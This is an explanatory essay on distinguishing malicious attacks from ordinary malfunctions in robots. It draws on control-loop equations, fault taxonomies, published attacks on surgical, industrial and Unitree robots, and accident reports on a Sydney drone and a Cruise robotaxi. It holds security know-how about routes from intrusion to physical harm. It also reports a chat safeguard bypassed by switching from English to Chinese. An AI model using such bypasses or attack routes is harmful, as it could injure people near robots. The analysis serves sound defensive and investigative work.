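# Attack or Malfunction: Telling Security-Induced Safety Failures in Robots from Ordinary Ones

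## Safety, security and the robot's control loop

A robot that hits someone, falls over or stops without warning may have malfunctioned, or someone may have attacked it, for example by feeding false signals to its sensors or changing its software. Engineers treat malfunctions as a safety problem and attacks as a security problem, and for a long time separate professions worked on the two.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, gives an example of how closely an attack can resemble a malfunction. Many mobile robots and self-driving cars detect obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and works out distances from the light that returns. Either a hostile laser pulse or an unlucky reflection can make the sensor misread a scene. If an obstacle drops out of the data and the robot drives into it, the mistake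 and the damage are the same whether the cause was an attack or chance.

### One wrong value in the loop

In both versions, the bad reading leads to a collision because the rest of the robot goes on working as designed. A robot runs through a loop of five steps, usually many times a second. Sensing turns physical quantities into numbers. State estimation combines those numbers into a best guess of where the robot is, how it is moving and what is around it. Planning picks a path. Control computes the commands that keep the robot on the path, and actuation turns those commands into force through motors, rotors or brakes. The resulting movement changes what the sensors measure in the next pass.

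Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of fault tolerance in machines that couple computing to physical processes, writes the loop as three equations:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command, $y_k$ is the measurement, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are disturbances to the motion and the measurement, respectively. The controller $\pi$ works from the estimate $\hat{x}_k$ and the planner's target $r_k$, and never has access to $x_k$.

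A warehouse robot might drive at 2 metres per second towards a pallet 5 metres away, scan ten times a second and need 1 metre to stop. If the pallet is missing from one scan, the estimator marks the space as free and the planner may route the robot through it. A tenth of a second later the pallet is back in the data and the planner picks another path, so nobody notices. If the pallet is missing from more than twenty scans in a row, the robot travels more than 4 metres and can no longer stop in time, even though every step after sensing has worked correctly on the data it received.

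A simpler robot shows the arithmetic of feedback. It has to follow a line on the floor, $x_k$ is its sideways distance from the line, and in each round the controller steers back by a fixed share $K$ of the distance it measures. If the measurement is wrong by $e_k$, then

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - K(x_k + e_k) = (1-K)\,x_k - K e_k$$

With $K = 0.5$, a single reading that is 20 centimetres off makes the robot swerve 10 centimetres from the line, and feedback then brings it back to 5 centimetres, then to 2.5. If every reading has the same 20-centimetre error, the robot settles 20 centimetres to one side of the line and stays there. Its measured distance is then exactly zero, so this sensor's readings alone give no sign of the error.

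Feedback can also make matters worse. With $K$ set to 1.2, the loop is aggressive but stable, and each deviation shrinks to a fifth of its size in the next round. If every measurement arrives one round late, the rule becomes $x_{k+1} = x_k - K x_{k-1}$, and the swings grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1.2}$, about 10 per cent, each round, doubling roughly every eight rounds. This happens even though every measurement is correct when taken. Bulusu describes the realistic form of this problem, in which a controller that is provably stable at its assumed sampling rate can lose that stability when an overrunning task in the operating system adds delay. A stability guarantee means that errors die out, or stay bounded as long as the disturbances stay bounded, but it holds only for the model and the timing that the designer assumed.

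In robots with learned components, the wrong value may be harder to identify. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that perception, planning and control modules rarely pass their uncertainty on to one another. The robot then moves fast on an uncertain reading when it could have slowed down and looked again, and small errors accumulate until something goes wrong, although no single component has broken. This argument comes from a survey of the field, not a count of accidents, but it gives investigators reason to doubt that every ordinary malfunction can be traced to a broken part.

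The error $e_k$ has the same effect in all of these equations whether an attacker's laser, a reflection or a loose connector produced it.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults for safety and security engineers alike. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. By this definition, a fault is a conclusion people reach by investigating, and two investigators may reach different ones.

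As Bulusu applies the terms to the control loop, a fault is a deviation in a signal from a sensor, an actuator or the software. An error is the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and a failure occurs when errors break a limit that safety or the mission depends on. In the LiDAR case, the missing points are the fault, the patch of floor wrongly marked as free is the error, and the collision is the failure. These labels depend on where the system boundary is drawn, because one component's failure is a fault for the next component. For an engineer who looks at the LiDAR alone, the stray light is the fault and the missing points are the failure.

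Many faults in robots never hurt anyone, because the chain from fault to harm often stops early. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and an error may disappear when fresh data overwrite it or a second sensor makes up for the first.

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults using eight questions, each with two possible answers. They ask whether a fault arose in development or in use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, whether it is natural or human-made, whether it is in hardware or software, and whether it is permanent or transient. For faults that people cause, they also ask whether the objective was malicious, whether the act was deliberate, and whether it was an accident or a case of incompetence. Of the 256 possible combinations of answers, they consider 31 likely, and six of those are malicious.

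Malicious faults come in two groups. Malicious logic includes a trapdoor that a developer plants before delivery and a virus that arrives later. Intrusion attempts come from outside the system during use and need not involve code. Examples include heating a chip, disturbing its power supply, and an administrator's abuse of access rights. The other 25 combinations are non-malicious and range from cosmic rays to bad management. They include deliberate acts, such as a designer's decision to save money on protection or an operator's decision to skip a procedure without seeing the danger. The scheme separates whether an act was deliberate from whether it was malicious, and confusing the two can easily lead to misjudging an accident.

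Avižienis and colleagues write that, in security terms, "a malicious external fault is an attack". An attack is therefore one kind of fault, so investigators need to distinguish malicious faults from non-malicious ones, rather than attacks from faults.

A classification by Bulusu applies this contrast to robots and similar machines. It describes every disturbance by its origin (unintentional, adversarial, or a mismatch between the software's model and the real machine), the layer where it first appears, and its effect (corrupted values, disturbed timing or a wrong model). GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals, is adversarial, appears in the sensor layer and corrupts values. A GPS error caused by signals bouncing off a building differs only in its origin, which is unintentional. Bulusu calls the three axes orthogonal, meaning that any origin can occur with any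 layer and any effect. Some combinations may still be more common than others, and an investigator who hopes to infer the origin from the layer and effect depends on such differences in frequency.

The same overlap runs through the properties that security engineers protect:

- **Integrity** means that nobody and nothing has improperly altered the robot's data, commands or software.
- **Availability** means that sensors, links and controls work at the moment the robot needs them.
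- **Confidentiality** means that camera images, maps and access keys stay with the people entitled to them.

Safety engineers already worried about integrity and availability. A corroded cable can damage the integrity of a signal just as a saboteur does, and the security definition of integrity only narrows "improper" changes to "unauthorized" ones. Kriaa (2016), a doctoral thesis on industrial control systems (power plants and factories, not robots), observes that office computing ranks confidentiality first and availability last, while control systems reverse the order. Losing a plant's control data can injure people, while leaking it mostly causes embarrassment. The same ranking is plausible for a moving robot, although stolen keys or maps can help someone prepare a later attack.

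### Three ways of drawing the line

German, Spanish and Chinese each have one word for both safety and security. English has two, but engineers have not agreed on how their meanings differ.

Safety and security are traditionally separated by intent, with safety covering random faults and unintended interactions and security covering deliberate adversaries. Kriaa adopts this split for industrial control and gives a good practical reason for it. Hazards are fairly stable over time, so records of past accidents help to predict future ones. An attacker's skill and motivation can change, so many security specialists distrust the probabilities that safety engineers use every day. Under this split, the reflection belongs to safety and the laser pulse to security. But the robot hit a person in the second case, and it is absurd to define safety in a way that excludes that injury.

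Another answer separates safety from security by the direction of harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), which proposes separate Chinese names for the two ideas, takes this distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby: safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system. This fits the case of the injured person well, because the laser acts on the robot, which is a security event, and the robot then acts on the person, which is a safety event. But a reflection also comes from the environment and acts on the robot, and nobody would call it a security breach. Zhao does not offer the distinction as a complete definition, and in practice has to add the word "threats" to the environment's side, which makes the distinction depend on intent again.

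It seems better, then, to use both distinctions together. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) does so for critical infrastructure. Its name stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental, and it crosses the first pair with the second. The resulting grid is more a tool for interpreting other people's definitions than a definition itself. Applying it to usage in the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications sectors revealed inconsistencies and overlaps. The two LiDAR accidents occupy neighbouring cells of such a grid. In both, the environment disturbs the system, which then harms its environment. They differ only in whether the cause is malicious or accidental.

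Feng and colleagues instead merge safety and security. They define the safety of a robot with learned intelligence as its ability to stay controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent when random faults, attacks, environmental anomalies and wrong models may all be present at once. They propose a measure for each property; for recoverability, it is how often and how quickly the robot's fallback routines succeed after engineers inject a fault. The definition is attractive to designers because a robot that stops in time when its LiDAR data go bad is protected whether the cause is a fault or an attack. It is of little use to investigators, who need to tell those causes apart afterwards, because it treats them all alike. It also counts a robot as less safe if its reasoning is opaque, even when no one is in danger.

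The distinction that works best for accidents defines safety by outcome and security by type of cause. Safety is freedom from unacceptable physical harm, whatever its cause, and security is protection against deliberate adversaries. An event can therefore concern both.

### Attack or no attack, harm or no harm

With the terms fixed in this way, four combinations are possible.

| | No harm, protection intact | Physical harm, or loss of protection against it |
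|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | Normal operation, including dormant faults and errors that die out | Ordinary safety failure: a reflection hides the pallet and the robot hits it |
| **Attack** | Security incident only: an intruder copies the robot's maps, or a laser hides the pallet for a single scan | Security-induced safety failure: a laser hides the pallet until the robot hits it |

The right-hand column includes lost protection because harm depends partly on luck. An intruder who disables the emergency stop makes the robot unsafe, even if nobody needs the stop that day.

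The lower right cell also requires a causal link between the attack and the injury. Suppose an intruder is copying camera images from a robot arm when a worn brake gives way and the arm drops on someone. The theft contributed nothing to the fall, so this is an ordinary safety failure that happened during an unrelated security incident. A security-induced safety failure is one that an adversary's action helped to cause, and that causal link is usually the hardest part to prove.

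### Cases that strain the definition

Jamming is interference that prevents a receiver from picking up a signal. It can be an attack, but a badly adjusted transmitter on a nearby roof can also cause it. If such a transmitter makes a drone lose its satellite signal and crash, the fault is external, human-made and non-malicious, and the crash is an ordinary safety failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that an intrusion attempt closely resembles a physical disturbance that "exploits" missing shielding.

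A harder case is a van driver who uses a jammer to hide from an employer's tracking system and causes a drone overhead to crash. The jamming is deliberate but not malicious toward the drone, because the driver had no objective concerning it and may not have known it was there. The crash therefore counts as ordinary, although one could reasonably object that the driver was still the employer's adversary. Even so, the case shows that proving deliberate jamming does not prove an attack on a particular robot.

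An insider can breach security without being an adversary. Suppose a technician in a hurry switches off a robot arm's speed limit without permission, and the arm strikes a colleague. Avižienis and colleagues define security as the absence of unauthorized access to, or handling of, a system's state, so by their definition security has failed. Their taxonomy classes the act as a deliberate, non-malicious fault. It may also be an incompetence fault, but they would leave that question to a board of inquiry or a court. Because the technician meant no harm, the injury is an ordinary safety failure, even though it involved breaking a security rule. The same act would have been an attack if the technician had intended to hurt the colleague.

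The last case is the most common in practice. For example, an attacker sends a robot a malformed message, the message overruns a buffer whose length a programmer forgot to check, and the robot lurches. The message is a malicious external fault, and the unchecked buffer is an internal development fault that is neither malicious nor deliberate. The robot would not have lurched without both. This is a security-induced safety failure because an adversary helped to cause the harm. The manufacturer's bug is still real, and a garbled message from a failing radio might have triggered it without an attacker.

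Such mixtures are normal. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can cause an error only if the system already contains a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. Every successful attack from outside therefore involves at least two faults, usually only one of them malicious, so the same accident can result from both an attack and an ordinary fault. In the LiDAR collision, the hostile pulse and the unlucky reflection may well have got in through the same weakness, a sensor that accepts stray light as a genuine return. An engineer who finds that weakness has found a real defect but still does not know whether there was an attack.

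## How an attack on a robot leads to physical harm

To cause physical harm, an attacker must use a weakness in the robot to change how it moves or to remove something that protects people from it. Someone must also be within reach at the time. Experiments on a surgical research robot in 2015 and 2016 and on a factory arm in 2017 examined this process in detail. The software in those machines is now old, but newer robots still depend on the same kind of control loop.

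### False measurements and changed settings

Suppose a drone holds its position by satellite navigation, and an attacker transmits false signals that make its computed position drift east at half a metre per second. The controller compensates by flying west at the same speed. After 20 seconds the drone is 10 metres west of where it should be and may have hit a wall, while the operator's map still shows it hovering in place. Each of the controller's corrections was right for the position it had computed, though the false signals may leave traces.

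An attacker can get a similar result without going near the sensor. A robot arm's controller stores a calibration value for each joint and uses it to convert the raw sensor reading into an angle. If an attacker shifts the shoulder's value by 1 degree, the hand of an arm with a reach of 80 centimetres misses its target by 1.4 centimetres, but the controller still calculates that the hand is exactly on target.

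In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues tested what an intruder could do to an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed factory arm that can lift 6 kilograms and has to work inside a cage. They found several ways to take over its main computer through the network without a valid password. An intruder could then alter the control settings, the calibration, the program for the job, or the robot's operating state. The intruder could also change the state shown to the operator without changing the actual state.

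For the control settings, they halved the first joint's proportional gain, which determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error. When they then programmed the hand to move in a straight horizontal line, it strayed less than 2 millimetres from its normal path.

The line-following robot described earlier shows why a weaker gain bends the path. Its controller removes a share $K$ of the error in each round. If the target also moves on by a distance $d$ in each round, the error settles where the two effects balance:

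$$x_{k+1} = (1-K)\,x_k + d \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{d}{K}$$

When $d$ is 1 millimetre and $K$ is 0.5, the robot trails its target by 2 millimetres, and halving $K$ doubles the lag to 4 millimetres. In a six-joint arm, halving $K$ for one joint makes it lag more than the other five, so the hand leaves the straight line. ABB's controller has further terms that reduce the lag, so this formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

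An attack that shifts a robot arm's position by two millimetres can ruin a workpiece. If the arm welds car bodies, the person injured may be a driver rather than a factory worker, and the injury may come long after the attack.

More extreme settings make the loop unstable or drive the joints past their mechanical limits. Quarta and colleagues prepared false calibration values for this purpose but did not run them, because they could have wrecked the robot. Instead, they showed the files to a technician who normally operated the arm, who confirmed that the effect would be destructive. They measured the small deviation, but their evidence for the violent one is the technician's judgement, backed by their own reading of the controller's code. ABB has since patched or mitigated all the flaws they reported.

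### Altered commands

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, made a robot's arms jump. They used the RAVEN II, a research robot not in clinical use, whose two arms carry out the hand movements of a surgeon at a separate console. Its software calculates a command for each motor a thousand times a second, checks the command against fixed limits and sends it to the circuit boards that drive the motors. The researchers installed malicious software that altered commands after this check, and the boards did not check them again.

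The arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and the robot then went into an emergency stop. In a few cases the jump broke the cables that move the arm. The surgeons the researchers consulted considered a jump of more than 1 millimetre in 1 or 2 milliseconds unsafe, because an instrument inside a patient could tear or perforate tissue.

Small errors in the motor commands changed the robot's state only if the malware kept them up for more than 64 milliseconds, or about 64 rounds of the control loop. Feedback corrected the shorter ones. Larger errors could do damage sooner, and the robot's own checks did not reliably catch them because they compared each command with a fixed limit and did not predict the movement it would cause. In 1,361 simulated runs with altered motor commands, the checks detected 81 per cent of the dangerous cases. They detected only 53 per cent in another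 1,925 runs, in which the malware altered the surgeon's inputs after they had reached the robot.

The researchers did most of these runs in simulation to avoid damaging the robot, and repeated representative ones on the real machine. They assumed that the attacker had already broken into the control computer. They cited known break-ins at hospitals to argue that this was realistic, but did not carry out a break-in themselves.

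Altering commands before they reach the robot is easier in one respect, because the commands may cross a public network. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, had students use a Raven II to move rubber blocks across a board. A computer between the console and the robot changed directions, rotations and the opening and closing of the grippers. Of the five people whose ratings the paper reports, one seems not to have noticed the attack. All five finished the task and adapted within about a second and a half, even when the computer completely inverted the robot's arms. Random mixtures of changes were harder to handle, and people dropped blocks, moved the arms out of the permitted area or set off the emergency stop.

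Rubber blocks tolerate rougher handling than tissue does, and a second and a half is a long time during an operation. The students also knew that an attack was possible, while a surgeon normally would not expect one.

Bonaci and colleagues describe a subtler attack that leaves the surgeon's commands alone and falsifies the video or force feedback. The surgeon then injures the patient by responding correctly to false information. They consider this attack harder to carry out, because the robot sends back so much data, but also harder to notice. Anyone who later examined the commands would find only genuine ones from the surgeon.

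### Lost links, delays and stops

An attacker can cause harm without changing any commands, by delaying or blocking them. Bonaci and colleagues added random delays to the traffic in both directions. Three students took 33 to 65 seconds to move the blocks without delay, and 229 to 745 seconds with delays of 300 to 700 milliseconds. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but the slowdown was large for each of them. In surgery, a slowdown can harm the patient by prolonging the operation.

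Lost messages disrupted the Raven II most when they came in bursts. The robot remained usable, though awkward, when the researchers discarded 55 per cent of its messages one at a time. When they discarded blocks of 100 consecutive messages, it already moved jerkily at loss rates of 20 per cent or less. A single missing message hardly matters if the next one arrives a millisecond later, but a missing block leaves the arm without guidance for a tenth of a second, or 100 rounds of the control loop.

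Encryption and authentication verify that a message comes from the surgeon and that nobody has altered it. They would have blocked many of the attacks in these experiments while using little computing power, but they cannot prevent messages from being lost.

The Raven II also halts by itself when a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. Bonaci and colleagues triggered this halt with a single false message, and by repeating such messages they kept anyone from restarting the robot. The safety function worked as designed, but the attackers triggered it at the wrong time.

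The danger of such a stop depends on what holds the robot up. A factory arm has a bolted base, and brakes that clamp when the power fails can hold its joints in place. The Raven II has such brakes on the first three joints of each arm. A stopped arm therefore usually stays where it is, although it may pin someone against a wall or leave an instrument inside a patient.

A drone stays in the air only while its rotors push against gravity. If the rotors stop at a height $h$, the drone hits the ground at about $\sqrt{2gh}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From 20 metres, it falls for two seconds and lands at roughly 70 kilometres per hour.

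Walking robots need continuous control as well, because for much of each step they are off balance and depend on the next foot landing in time. If the joints lock in mid-step, the robot tips over like a rigid pole. For a robot whose mass sits at a height $l$ above its feet, an initial lean $\theta_0$ grows roughly as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$$

If $l$ is 0.7 metres, a 2-degree lean grows past 30 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. If the motors lose power instead of locking, the knees buckle and the robot eventually collapses on whoever is beside it. A four-legged robot can usually lock its joints safely when standing still, but may fall if it is trotting.

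When something goes wrong, these machines have to perform a manoeuvre to stay safe, such as a controlled landing or a crouch. The manoeuvre needs working motors and sensors, and an attacker may be able to predict it. For example, someone who knows that a drone lands when it loses its radio link can jam the link while the drone is over a motorway.

The opposite attack disables a stop that people need. Quarta and colleagues warn that some manufacturers implement the emergency stop in software or put the button on a wireless handset, where an intruder might block its signal. The button on their test robot was wired directly to a safety board that users could not reprogram. An operator who saw the arm moving incorrectly could therefore still stop it, even if an intruder controlled the main computer.

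Both kinds of attack are a concern for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Spain's national cybersecurity agency has published an advisory on three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. One gives anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi access to its controls, including the emergency stop, without a login. Another lets an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. The agency knew of no fix.

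### Leaked keys, maps and video

A stolen map or video recording can lead to physical harm indirectly, by helping an attacker get in, choose a target or pick the right moment.

The malware of Alemzadeh and colleagues needed information about the robot's state to time its attack. The brakes of the RAVEN II hold the arms until the surgeon presses a foot pedal, so altered motor commands have no effect before then. The researchers recorded the unencrypted traffic between the control software and the motor boards, compared several sessions and worked out which part of the traffic indicated the robot's state. The malware could then wait until the surgeon was operating. Chung, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the same threat on the RAVEN II in *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications* and designed a safety engine to counter it.

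Besides improving the timing of an attack, a leaked key can often let an attacker send commands that the robot accepts as genuine. Changing a key is easy if each robot has its own, but if the manufacturer has built the same key into every unit, a single leak exposes the whole product line and the manufacturer has to update every robot.

### Guards, displays and staged obstacles

An attacker can also directly target the safeguards that keep people and robots apart. Many factories put a light curtain, a row of light beams, in front of a robot arm and stop the arm when someone breaks a beam. If people walk at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres from the arm. If an attacker moves it to 0.3 metres, a person who walks through it reaches the arm in about 0.2 seconds, while the arm is still moving. The curtain, the controller and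 the brakes would all still pass their functional tests.

Quarta and colleagues modified the software of the handheld control unit to mislead the operator. Its screen showed the motors as off and the robot in manual mode when the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. An operator who relies on the screen may step into the cage, and the attacker can then start the arm. The researchers demonstrated the false display but did not put anyone at risk to test the rest of the scenario.

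They also examined the software of YuMi, an ABB robot that works beside people without a cage. A software panel switches YuMi between manual and automatic mode. They inferred from the code that an intruder might be able to change the mode unnoticed, but they had no YuMi on which to test this.

Users, as well as adversaries, sometimes tamper with a robot's guards. In a small survey of 20 people by the same team, about 30 per cent found the standard protection on their robots too limiting for some uses, and 60 per cent had customised it.

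Some attacks need no access to the robot. Someone could leave a box on a pavement so that a delivery robot steers around it into the road, or cover the markings that a warehouse robot follows. In the first case, the robot's sensors correctly detect the box and its position. Nobody has altered data, blocked a function or stolen information, so the attack violates none of the three properties that security engineers usually protect. Quarta and colleagues would not call it an attack, because they count only harm that begins through a digital route. It is an attack under the broader definition, which covers any malicious external fault, and an investigator who searches only the robot's computers will miss it.

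### Current exposure: the Unitree Go2 and G1

Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells walking robots to laboratories, companies and private buyers, and researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in them. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a way to take complete control of four models over Bluetooth. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, they said that one infected robot could infect others within range.

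*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ten flaws in Unitree's Go2 robot dog. All units used the same encryption key during set-up, and anyone could extract it from the phone app. The robot accepted remote logins with a trivial factory password that owners never had to change. The app did not check whether it was talking to Unitree's real server, and it forwarded movement commands from other apps on the same phone. Weak ownership checks in the cloud service let a stranger claim a robot or remove its owner. An attacker could also copy and replace the main computer's software through a USB port.

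Another of the ten flaws was in the robot's chat function, which refused improper requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese. Huang and colleagues showed only that this produced offensive conversation, but they argue that this kind of bypass could lead to unsafe movements where speech controls the robot.

The other flaws are more directly connected to movement. An intruder who can log in can change the control programs or switch off safety functions, which makes possible all the routes to harm described above, from altered motor commands to a stop in mid-stride. The researchers demonstrated the flaws by intercepting traffic, taking the app apart, forging requests and reading out the robot's memory. These methods show that access is possible, but not how badly a Go2 could hurt someone.

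*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) demonstrated two more ways to take over the Go2, one on software version 1.1.7 and the other on the later version 1.1.11. In both demonstrations, a key press on the robot's handheld controller set off the malicious code, an arrangement that allowed the compromise to persist. The owner can therefore trigger such an attack long after the attacker has left.

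In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme also disclosed two ways to hack the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot that costs about 20,000 dollars. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes both. The first runs through the robot's own network and exploits poor checks on files sent to its chat service. The second starts over Bluetooth and needs no pairing or password. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key, and Unitree's cloud service decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme used the key and other bugs in the robot's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth software to gain unrestricted access. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that this access included the computer that controls walking.

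Laflamme also showed, using two robots in the same room, that one G1 could pass the attack on to another. How far it would spread through a warehouse is unknown. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that both methods of entry require an attacker or an infected robot to be close by. Laflamme warned that an intruder could disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 40 kilograms. Paganini quotes this as a possible consequence, but it is not among the demonstrated steps.

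Unitree fixed the cloud service between 1 July and 6 August 2026, before the disclosure, and it now checks ownership before releasing a key. The bugs in the robot itself took longer to fix. An advisory by the security firm VulnCheck, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, lists all software up to version 1.5.2 as affected, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed the bugs. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that this version is said to block the Bluetooth attack, although Laflamme has not checked this. Someone who obtained a robot's key before July could presumably still use it on older software, unless the key has changed since.

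The exposure extends well beyond one manufacturer. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, in the database's first figures, 167 of the 255 entries specific to robots described flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any user action. Only 127 of the 255 had confirmed evidence of a fix. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own assessment and that it had not observed such attacks.

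Every G1 with the affected software has these flaws, including one that slips on a wet floor without being attacked. Finding them in a robot that fell on someone therefore does not make an attack more likely than for any other G1 with that software. But because of the flaws, investigators cannot rule out an attack, and they know what to check, such as whether the robot joined an unfamiliar Wi-Fi network or whether its control programs differ from Unitree's originals.

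## How the same harm happens without an attacker

Robots also hurt people without an attacker, and the failure can begin at any step of the control loop. In a drone accident in Sydney, it began with a sensor. In a robotaxi accident in San Francisco, most of the sensor data were sound, but the software misinterpreted them.

### A failed compass: the Sydney drone

On 15 January 2021, a DJI Inspire 2, a camera drone weighing about 4 kilograms, took off from a marina in Darling Harbour. After about eight seconds it pitched steeply forward and accelerated, according to flight data in the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Loss of control and collision with terrain involving DJI Inspire 2* (2022). The pilot's stick movements had no effect. The drone reached its top speed of 94 kilometres per hour and flew almost straight until it shattered a hotel window about 330 metres from its starting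 point. Flying glass slightly injured the person in the room.

The trouble had started about one second after take-off, when strong magnetic interference disturbed the drone's only compass. According to an analysis by DJI, the manufacturer, the compass then sent false data to the unit that measures the drone's motion. That unit's acceleration readings became unstable, and the drone lost directional control.

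A drone needs to know which way it is facing in order to turn "go back west" into "tilt left" or "tilt forward". In a simplified model, the drone is a distance $r$ from the point it should hold, flies back at a speed $kr$, and has its heading wrong by an angle $\psi$. The distance then changes as

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -k\,r\cos\psi$$

If the heading is wrong by less than 90 degrees, the cosine is positive and the drone still gets back, though on a curved path. Beyond 90 degrees, every correction takes it further away. With $k = 0.5$ per second and the heading exactly reversed, a drone that starts 1 metre off flies away in a straight line and is 12 metres off after five seconds. This shows how a bad compass can make a drone fly away, but it does not reconstruct the Sydney flight, because the ATSB does not give the size of the heading error and the unstable acceleration readings must have mattered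 too.

The Inspire 2 had protections against flying away, and none of them worked here. Its failsafe automatically returns it to the take-off point, but only after the control signal has been lost for more than three seconds, and the pilot's signal was still arriving. The failsafe also needs a working compass, so it would have failed even if the signal had been lost. The drone can switch automatically to a manual mode that uses neither compass nor GPS, but after compass interference it does so only if its vision system is also unavailable, and the vision system was working. Automatic braking for obstacles is effective only up to 50 kilometres per hour.

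DJI told the ATSB that the pilot could have regained control by switching to manual mode. But at top speed the drone covers 330 metres in less than 13 seconds, which is very little time to diagnose a compass failure.

The ATSB does not identify the source of the interference or discuss whether anyone caused it on purpose. The drone had flown normally from the same marina less than an hour earlier, so the source may have been temporary or confined to one spot. Steel structures and power cables can disturb a compass at close range. The accident counts as an ordinary failure because nothing in the evidence suggests an attack, although nobody has shown what produced the magnetic field.

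Another Inspire 2 crashed on a British construction site in February 2020. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, considers it likely that the drone had not set its home point correctly, although the pilot's screen showed it in the right place. Poor GPS and compass data made matters worse.

### Wrong conclusions: the Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) published a root-cause analysis it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the analysis's scattered timelines into one and drew harsher conclusions from them.

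The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side at a green light. A woman crossing against the signal walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one |
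| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.3 | The taxi classifies her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again, with the woman underneath |
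| 3.8 | Her body resists the movement and a front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds makes the software end the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

Until the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi correctly detected, classified and tracked both of them. Its learned prediction model did not predict that either would enter its lane. After the collision, the taxi recognised the woman only intermittently, and it finally braked because it detected something unidentified in the road.

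Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had sent the brake command at the moment she landed. It was doing 8.2 metres per second, and stopping within 6.55 metres takes a deceleration of

$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{8.2^2}{2 \times 6.55} \approx 5.1 \text{ m/s}^2$$

or about half of $g$, plus some allowance for the delay before the brakes bite. The command came half a second later. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well, and that the taxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

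Koopman objects that the danger was visible much earlier. The taxi had more than doubled its speed while a pedestrian was still crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time. It then had her in view, stuck in the path of a moving car a few feet away. The two assessments use the same data and differ mainly in whether they compare the taxi with a human driver or with what its sensors and reaction time made possible. Koopman uses the second standard, which seems fair because the taxi's makers advertise its sensors and reaction time.

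The dragging is easier to explain. After a collision, the software used the last tracked position of the object to work out which side of the car had been hit. When it last tracked the woman, she was so close that the lidar sensors could detect little more than one raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, whereas a side impact required the taxi to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not recognise the position and the taxi drove on.

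On this account, either a correct impact location or a correct map would probably have kept the car where it was. The software had stopped recognising a person, but this made no difference because after a collision it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian.

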